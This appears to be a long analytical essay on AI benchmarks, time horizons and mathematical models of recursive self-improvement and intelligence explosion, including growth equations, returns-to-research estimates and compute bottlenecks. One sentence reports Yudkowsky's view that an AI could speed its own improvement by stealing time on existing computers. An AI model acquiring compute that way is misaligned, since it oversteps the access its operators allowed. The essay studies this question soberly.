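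These results show that machines outperform people on many well-posed problems, though others, such as P versus NP, remain open. This advantage doesn't extend evenly even to neighbouring fields. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* finds that it trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software. Models do worse still on tasks that require judgement. In November, METR tested models on scoring philosophical arguments and designing new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models scored the arguments less well than people did, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

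None of these tests involves physical work. Driving is the physical job in which machines have the best record. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, and in the company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet California barred them from freeways in November 2026 after several drove into a construction closure that most human drivers would have recognised. Driving also suits machines unusually well, because roads have markings, maps and written rules. Plumbing, nursing and most building work have much less of this structure, and they require hands. A machine's success at computer work is therefore little evidence that it could do these jobs.

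### What the tests leave out

Test designers need tasks they can grade, and such tasks favour machines because developers train models by rewarding answers that a program can verify. Models therefore improve fastest on the work that is easiest to test. METR found that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole work instead of relying on an automatic score.

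Time-horizon tasks also all come with everything needed to do them, and none involves going back and forth with a person, whereas most projects that last months require people to work together (METR, 2026). A client who asks for "a better website" may not know what would count as better until seeing a draft. A model that can finish a week-long task with a precise specification might still be unable to do this job, because much of the work is finding out what to do.

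METR's professionals also start each task without knowing the project, so its two-hour tasks are ones a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need far less time. A machine that matches the new hire could therefore still take longer to brief, and cost more to use, than an experienced colleague.

Records from inside AI companies suggest that the resulting gap between benchmarks and real work is large. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, while on METR's suite the task length for 50 per cent success is about a week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80 per cent success. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models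 of September 2026, which Naam calculates is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes that OpenAI's data show for its own work. Part of the gap has nothing to do with the machine, because real requests include some that nobody could fulfil, and test designers remove those. Even so, benchmark horizons clearly can't be used as estimates of horizons at work.

Rare errors can matter more than the success rate. Suppose one accepted result in a thousand contains a hidden mistake that costs $50,000. This adds an average of $50 per result and raises the cost of the $68 job to $118. If the rate is one in 250, it adds $200 and eliminates the saving. A test with a few hundred tasks is too small to distinguish these rates. People make expensive mistakes too, so the comparison should use the difference between the machine's error rate and theirs, but few employers know either one.

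Supervision costs money even when nothing goes wrong, because someone has to write the instructions, answer questions and fit the result into other work. *GPT-6 Astra*, an enthusiastic early review by Latent.Space (2026), describes the model as an AI engineer for less than $6 an hour. At $6 an hour, five hours of the model's time costs as much as half an hour of a $60-an-hour supervisor's. Cheap hours can also add up to a large bill. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up $23,000 a day in charges for coding agents, which is many times a day's pay.

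### Whether the remaining tasks keep jobs human

These gaps support the view that people will keep whole jobs because machines can't do a few of the tasks involved. If a machine does nine-tenths of a job instantly and for free, a person must still do the last tenth, so output per person can rise at most tenfold. Small error rates also add up when every part has to be right. A machine that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time completes a 20-step project without error only 54 per cent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar bottleneck in AI research, where a shortage of people could hold back progress if agents lack the "taste" to choose good directions.

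The reply is that the list of such tasks is shrinking faster than informed people expect. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, a model had reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. In November, METR found a time horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, though on a revised set of tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, the share of projects that the best agent could not do to a professional standard fell from 97.5 to 58.7 per cent in thirteen months.

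Recent trends make it unwise to assume that any particular task will always need a person. They are weaker evidence that machines will master the last tasks as quickly as the earlier ones, because most of the measured gains came on work with clear instructions and results that could be graded. METR's tests of judgement are too new to show a trend.

Employment in a job can also shrink without the job disappearing. If machines do nine-tenths of the work and customers want no more of it than before, one person can do what remains of ten people's jobs. If lower prices lead customers to buy ten times as much, all ten people stay employed, each doing only the part that machines can't.

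## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement could make progress speed up, settle at a steady rate or gradually stop, depending on how much each round of improvement adds to the next and how long a round takes. Researchers can use mathematical models to work out what follows from different assumptions about both, but they need measurements to find out which assumptions are true.

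### Good's argument and its main premise

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion comes down to three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
2. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine can design one better than itself.
3. The same holds for each successor, so machine intelligence keeps rising and leaves human intelligence far behind.

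Good left the second step unstated, and Chalmers supplied it. The first two steps establish that the second machine is better than the first, but not by how much, and the third step holds only if the improvements stay reasonably large. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains halve each time (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent), intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

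Chalmers's tighter version makes the size of the gains explicit:

1. If there is ever a machine more intelligent than any person, there is a first one, and it exceeds its creator's intelligence by some ratio.
2. Each machine in the line will create a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, unless something stops it from using its abilities.
3. A long enough line of such machines ends in superintelligence.
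4. So if there is ever a machine more intelligent than any person, superintelligence will follow unless something stops it.

The first premise is true by definition and the third is close to arithmetic, so the conclusion depends on the second. That premise assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

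Chalmers supports the thesis by pointing out that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or nothing important. This is weak evidence for a long series of gains, because it compares two people at a time when nobody had built a computer. A machine already far better than Turing might gain much less from another 10 per cent of design ability. Chalmers also argues that the thesis needs to hold only for one type of machine, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

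### Solomonoff's machine researchers

Good's argument doesn't establish how long an explosion would take. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, estimated this in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) by modeling the number of machine researchers. His model assumes a fixed yearly budget for buying computers that do computer science as well as people do.

Let c be the size of the research community, counting people and machines together, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. Let s be the yearly budget, in units chosen so that s = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community each year at starting prices. Then

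dc/dt = s × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c.

In the first equation, the community grows by whatever the budget buys. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. The constant 0.173 is (ln 2)/4, so the human community alone doubles computing power per dollar every four years, and a community twice as large doubles it every two years.

The same budget therefore buys more researchers each year, and the extra researchers bring prices down faster. Solomonoff calculates that c reaches infinity after 4.62 years if s is 1, 11.11 years if s is 0.1, and 21.51 years if s is 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the time less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than the money.

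Solomonoff's main example starts when 10,000 machines with the computing power of a human brain cost $100 million. With $10 million a year to spend, s is 0.1 and the equations reach infinity in about 11 years. He didn't believe this would happen, writing that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations have stopped applying. He expected a community perhaps a hundred times larger by then. He thought the doubtful assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, since each stage so far had needed a new technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

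The model also assumes that research never gets harder, so the fiftieth doubling of computing power takes the same amount of work as the first. This has not been true of chips, where the industry has needed more and more researchers to keep up its rate of improvement.

### The standard growth equation

Economists allow for research getting harder by using an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models adapt it to AI. The original equation is

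dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling L multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. Jones took λ to be at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With the same number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

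With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, progress keeps slowing down. At β = 0.4, for example, each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the one before.

AI changes this because the technology can supply its own researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the compute available for research. If AI does all the research, then L = C × A, so twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

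dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If the stock of chips is fixed, δC^λ is a constant. Calling it k, and calling the exponent r, gives the standard model:

dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β.

Each doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) = 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. Solving the equation gives the same result, because the time to go from A to 2A is proportional to A^(1−r).

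Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which makes r greater than 1. In the next table, the first doubling in each case takes 12 months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Ten doublings in total (about 1,000-fold) | 242 months | 120 months | 70 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |

An r of 1.2 could come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. Each doubling then takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and after 70 months the doubling time is down to 3 months. If the equation kept holding, infinitely many doublings would fit within about 93 months, which is a finite-time singularity. If the doubling time can't fall below 3 months, growth is instead exponential from month 70, at 16-fold a year, and efficiency in month 93 would be about 200,000 times its starting level.

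Swapping the two values, so that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, gives r = 0.8. The first ten doublings then take 20 years, and the eleventh takes another four. Progress never stops, but it keeps slowing even though machines do all the research. Automation still makes a large difference. With the same λ and β, a fixed number of human researchers starting at the same speed would need about 122 years for those ten doublings.

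The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. It is 1.5 in the first example and 0.67 in the second, and it is above 1 exactly when r is. Economists can estimate this ratio from past data without knowing λ and β separately.

Ord notes that this model describes growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also look for ways to make themselves more intelligent. But the model also assumes that AI can already do all the research and that no other input to the research has to grow, so progress could be slower than it predicts if either assumption is wrong.

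### Growth without a singularity

In the standard model, A becomes infinite at a finite date whenever r is above 1. Ord shows that this comes partly from assuming that progress depends on a fixed power of A. If dA/dt = A × ln A instead, growth eventually outruns every exponential but A stays finite at every date, as it does when successive doublings take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and so on. Growth could take this form if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slightly as the community grows, in proportion to ln A. Ord considers this a narrow case, because duplicated work or harder ideas could easily make growth slower than this.

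A more important correction is to include generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes. In the standard equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In reality, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so reaching infinite capability takes infinitely many rounds. If every round takes at least a day, only a finite number can happen before any given date. A singularity therefore requires generation time to approach zero.

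Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and capability rises without limit as the rounds continue. Halving the generation time in every round meets the first condition, but rounds of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on do not, because their total grows without limit. The second condition is much easier to meet, since adding the same small amount of capability in every round is enough. Larger improvements can't make up for a generation time that stops falling.

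Doubling time can keep shrinking without leading to a singularity. Suppose a laboratory releases one new system a year, and successive releases improve efficiency 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If the pattern continued, the gains would soon be enormous, but there would be no singularity, because the laboratory would still release only one system a year.

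Ord thinks generation time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. A new chip-making technology can take decades to develop, and better methods of training a large model take months. An AI agent can redesign the software around its model in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

He considers it plausible that generation time will reach a minimum while each generation still improves capability by a fixed percentage. Growth would be exponential at first, at the speed of human research, then faster than exponential while machines shorten each generation. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would be exponential again, at the speed of machine research, until capability approached some upper limit and levelled off.

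Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit with a different model. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, as the boost that an improvement gives to later research divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. With a value of 2, the effect can at most double in each cycle, however fast the research is.

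In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that AI research has become self-amplifying, and a laboratory could cross the threshold of 1 before anyone noticed progress accelerating. Self-amplification can also be temporary, because the reproduction number falls below 1 again if progress gets hard enough.

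The choice of scale makes these patterns harder to detect. A chess player's Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so a program that gains the same number of Elo points every year improves linearly on that scale but exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers's proportionality thesis has the same problem, because equal percentage gains on one scale are shrinking percentage gains on the logarithm of that scale. He therefore restricts the thesis to scales that fit our ordinary judgements of intelligence.

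Ord shows that whether there is a singularity depends less on the choice of scale than it might seem, because if a quantity reaches infinity, its logarithm does too, on the same date. But some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time between a machine's errors becomes infinite once it stops making errors. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR uses, which a machine could achieve while lacking other abilities.

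A run of rising growth rates therefore can't confirm that a singularity is coming. If capability kept growing in the pattern of 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, it would eventually outgrow any exponential but never become infinite. Ord doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

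### What the feedback loop has to achieve

The standard model puts the whole feedback process into one exponent. Cunningham and colleagues divide it into separate links, each with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input. In their basic model, progress in algorithms accelerates without more staff or chips if

a + (b × c) > 1.

Here a is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new discoveries, b is the effect of efficiency on AI capability, and c is the effect of AI capability on the rate of discoveries. The value of a is usually below 1 because earlier discoveries make the next ones harder. The product b × c is the strength of the "core feedback loop".

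Suppose a is 0.4, a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises the rate of discoveries by 0.35 per cent. The total is then 0.4 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.1, and progress accelerates. If the same gain in capability raises the rate of discoveries by only 0.25 per cent, the total is 0.9 and progress slows. The standard model is a special case in which a is 1 − β, b is 1 and c is λ, so the total is r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is currently too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

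The links can also change as AI improves. A shortage of human judgement, chips for experiments or good data could weaken the effect of capability on discoveries, so research that is accelerating now may stop accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will help with some parts of training more than others. For example, a training run might use half its compute on each of two processes, of which AI can improve only the second. Cutting the second process's compute to a tenth would reduce the total to 55 per cent of the original, and cutting it to zero would reduce the total to 50 per cent. Efficiency can therefore at most double until something improves the first process.

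Acceleration inside a laboratory might also have little effect outside it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, or skill at finding better algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful across the economy. Only narrow capability contributes to the self-improvement loop. AI could become much better at reducing training costs while its usefulness to hospitals improved slowly, perhaps because data on hospital work was scarce. Broad capability would accelerate as well only if its link to algorithmic efficiency did not weaken too quickly.

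They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, mostly in work that a computer can easily check, such as software and mathematics. But a system with only narrow skills might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

Some feedback loops run through several technologies. Tom Davidson and colleagues analyse these in the working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues build on. Davidson and colleagues give each pair of technologies a number, the percentage by which progress in one speeds up when the other improves by 1 per cent. These numbers form a square matrix, and progress accelerates when its dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1. This eigenvalue plays the same role for the network as r does for a single technology.

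For example, suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either software or chips speeds up research on that technology by 0.6 per cent and research on the other by 0.5 per cent. Neither technology could sustain acceleration alone, since 0.6 is less than 1. But when both improve by 1 per cent, research on each speeds up by 1.1 per cent. The dominant eigenvalue is 1.1, and since this exceeds 1, the two accelerate together.

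Revenue can also create a feedback loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for chips and data that make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can operate within one company or across an economy, and that it could sustain acceleration even if better algorithms alone could not. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower than loops within software.

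### Whether one system could pull far ahead

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether a single AI project could improve itself until it was far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought this unlikely, because progress comes from many innovations spread across an economy. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives a rough summary of Hanson's view, which he says Hanson had not confirmed. In this summary, billions of people already reinvest their discoveries in further progress, which has produced roughly exponential growth for many decades. A single AI would contribute only a tiny part of all research, so it would gain more from everyone else's work than from improving itself. As AI labour became cheaper, the whole economy would gradually grow faster.

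Gradual change in this sense could still be very fast. Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers run emulations of human brains as workers, and he predicted that it would double every one to twelve months. The world economy now takes a couple of decades to double.

Yudkowsky replies that past economic growth is a poor guide because people could never use their discoveries to improve their own brains. Farming, science and computers made people richer, but didn't give them larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could use its discoveries to improve its equivalents of all three. He also argues that returns to better brain design don't seem to have diminished sharply during human evolution, because successive large gains in our ancestors' intelligence didn't each take ten times as long as the one before. This second argument is weaker, because the time natural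 selection needed may have little to do with the effort engineers would need.

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show why the speed of reinvestment matters. Each generation of neutrons in the reactor was 1.0006 times as large as the last, and the total doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had alone multiplied by 1.0006 each generation, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second. In Ord's terms, the gain per generation would have been the same but the generation time far shorter. Yudkowsky expects an AI to be able to reinvest quickly by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

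The newer models support part of Yudkowsky's position and part of Hanson's. The step L = C × A expresses Yudkowsky's main point, since it lets better technology immediately increase the number of researchers, which human societies can't do. But Burtsev finds that a group of laboratories that share improvements can become self-amplifying even when each laboratory has a reproduction number below 1. Acceleration could therefore be spread across laboratories rather than confined to a single system, as Hanson expects, and still be rapid.

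Whether a leader pulls away depends on how quickly rivals catch up compared with how quickly AI improves. If rivals are always six months behind, the leader's efficiency is 1.4 times theirs when efficiency doubles every year, and four times theirs when it doubles every three months. That advantage would grow if the leader stopped sharing its methods, and shrink if researchers and ideas moved quickly between laboratories.

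### Whether the growth premise has enough support

Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption in his argument, but none of the 27 authors who commented on his paper in a special journal issue focused on it. The philosopher David Thorstad later did, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that predicting sustained, rapid growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have offered little. He thinks the existing evidence favours diminishing returns. Ideas become harder to find in one field after another, progress stalls when any necessary input runs short, and huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest improvements in performance.

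Yudkowsky had described an extreme version of this possibility, which he called an "intelligence fizzle". If each equal gain in performance takes a multiple of the effort needed for the previous one, a million machines as able as John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one such machine. Each round of reinvestment would add less than the last, and the process would soon level off.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type. He replies that a 10 per cent gain in intellectual ability might lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10 per cent. Machine designers could also abandon a line of development that had stopped yielding improvements and switch to a very different design. He adds that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the same effects as an intelligence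 explosion.

The standard growth model already includes diminishing returns, through β, and they don't prevent acceleration if the growing number of AI researchers more than compensates. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate, because λ might still be larger than β. Modest gains in performance can also result from the scale used to measure it, as with chess ratings.

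None of this is the evidence Thorstad asks for. Good's argument doesn't show that λ is larger than β, and even if it has been so far, that might change within a few doublings. But growth doesn't have to continue indefinitely to matter. In the worked example, r could fall from 1.2 to 0.8 after the tenth doubling, and AI would still have become a thousand times more efficient in under six years. A laboratory could then run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips. We can't work out from the growth equation whether so many researchers, each no more intelligent than before, would find a way to build a superintelligence.

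## Measured returns to AI research and the limits set by computing power

Machine researchers can speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips only if the return to research is above 1, meaning that efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of research effort. Central estimates for software and AI mostly lie between 0.8 and 4. But these estimates come from years when laboratories were also buying many more chips, so they are a doubtful guide to progress on a fixed stock.

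### Estimates from the history of research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues established the approach of comparing growth in output with growth in research effort. They found that computer chips, farming and drug development required more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. Doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

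The return for chips was about 5, since density doubled about 21 times over the period while research effort doubled only about four times. Progress still didn't accelerate, because chips do not design their own successors and the industry had to hire every extra researcher.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared Bloom's simple ratio with three statistical methods and applied them to software. One case was Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers kept reducing the computing power it needed to play at a given strength between 2013 and 2024. The estimated return was about 0.83, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.53 to 1.12. At the central value, if a chess program did its own research, its progress would gradually slow.

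The main difficulty is counting research effort. For Stockfish, one could count the people who work on the leading chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrower count often grows much faster because it starts from a smaller base, which makes the return look lower. Either count can miss ideas borrowed from other fields and growth in the computers used for experiments. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming effort made no difference.

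Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected the estimates of returns to AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) estimated the return at 1 to 4 by dividing the rate of efficiency gains in several fields by the growth of research inputs. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) based their estimate on computer vision, in which programs interpret images. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the return for both vision and language models.

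| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else ran short. A year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. With a return of 0.83, progress would slow down instead.

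Counting chips for experiments as a research input can move the estimated return from above the threshold of 1 to below it. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the return counting only staff was ln 3 ÷ ln 2.3, or about 1.3. Tadepalli reports a version in which chips make up two-thirds of research spending and grow 3.7-fold a year. Research effort then grows about 3.2-fold a year, and the return drops to about 0.95.

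### When more researchers need more chips

Most ideas for improving AI need testing, and tests use chips. If a laboratory gained a million machine researchers but no chips, many of them might have to wait for experiments. How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). The usual formula for research effort F is

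F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour, human or machine, and γ sets the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, however many researchers there are.

The ceiling on research effort can be very high. If labour and computing power both start at 1 with equal weights, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 32 when σ is 0.83. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar figure of about 30 for the second case. A 30-fold speed-up would fit a year of progress into about 12 days, which is very rapid even though the limit on chips would prevent a singularity.

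Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A firm that wants to keep costs down will use more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and σ measures how much more. If σ is 2, the firm uses 2 per cent more compute per researcher when wages rise 1 per cent relative to the price of compute.

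Their first calculation treats all research compute as the input and gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose by even more, so compute and labor look like good substitutes.

The second calculation assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models. It divides research compute by training compute to get the number of such experiments a laboratory could run. This gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, where extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The answer reverses because leading models grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper.

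Neither result is reliable. There were only 27 observations, one per firm per year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, although that number is the subject of the second calculation. It also puts the same compute figures on both sides of the equation, so the second estimate reflects how headcount moved with relative prices rather than how many experiments the firms ran. Pricing compute differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, moving it below 1.

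The ratio of compute to researchers in the field has changed by several powers of ten, and progress has not stopped for lack of either. This is some indirect evidence against a very low σ for compute in general. It is weaker evidence against a need for full-size experiments, because laboratories have kept buying enough chips to run them.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful tests. A fixed advantage like this doesn't remove the ceiling in Whitfill and Wu's model, but the ceiling would keep rising if machine researchers got steadily better at predicting large results from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, but find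 the evidence mixed.

### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

Chips may also limit progress because some of the best algorithms are much better than their predecessors only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining a small language model with one component changed at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes gave less than a twofold efficiency gain. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, far below the 21.7-fold product of the separate gains.

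The main exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the accuracy target rose, and reached 352-fold when extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2023. At that scale, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and 88 per cent of the doublings in that total depend on scale. In a tiny training run of 10^16 FLOP, the decade's progress may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

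The figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had only 29 million weights. LSTMs might also do better with different settings, since researchers have tuned them far less than transformers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed published results from 230 models, credited the transformer with only about a sevenfold gain. Counted in doublings, that is 20 per cent of the total gain, compared with 72 per cent in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.

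If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a halt in the growth of training compute would also remove most of the past source of algorithmic gains. The part that didn't depend on scale amounts to only about 9 per cent a year. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until more chips arrive.

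A shortage of compute could also make good algorithms harder to discover. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A laboratory that tested only small models might reject an idea as important as the transformer because its early results looked modest.

On the other hand, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their employers were paying for large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do. We can't tell from the historical record how well such a search would go, because no leading laboratory has had to rely on one.

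### The 15 per cent threshold

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined the available measurements into a rough test of whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Acceleration requires that

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × response of the index to efficiency > 1.

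They assumed that both algorithmic efficiency and research effort triple each year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. From the relation between models' scores and their training compute, they took a response of 6.5, which means that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). The condition becomes

1 × (gain per point) × 6.5 > 1,

so each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. It would meet the condition if adopting it made the company's research 15 per cent more productive.

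The estimate of the actual gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

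The result is very sensitive to the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates as low as 1.5-fold a year for small training runs. At the other end is a tenfold estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which covers the whole development process. Putting each into the same formula, with research effort still tripling, gives:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
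|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42 per cent |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15 per cent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

With the tenfold estimate, the reported 9 per cent would already be enough. With the 1.5-fold estimate, it would be far too little.

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Staff counts include people who do no research, and laboratories don't publish how they split spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows more than threefold a year and efficiency does not, the return is below 1 and the threshold is above 15 per cent.

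The response of 6.5 comes from training compute and assumes that better algorithms and more chips raise the score in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues' results count against this assumption, because an algorithm that works well only at large scale can't replace the chips it needs.

The fourfold figure is probably the weakest input. Survey respondents estimated their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think they very likely overestimated it. A twofold gain would give only 4 per cent per point. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, not the model used to count the 16 points. A person who works four times as fast doesn't produce four times as much research if experiments take as long as before.

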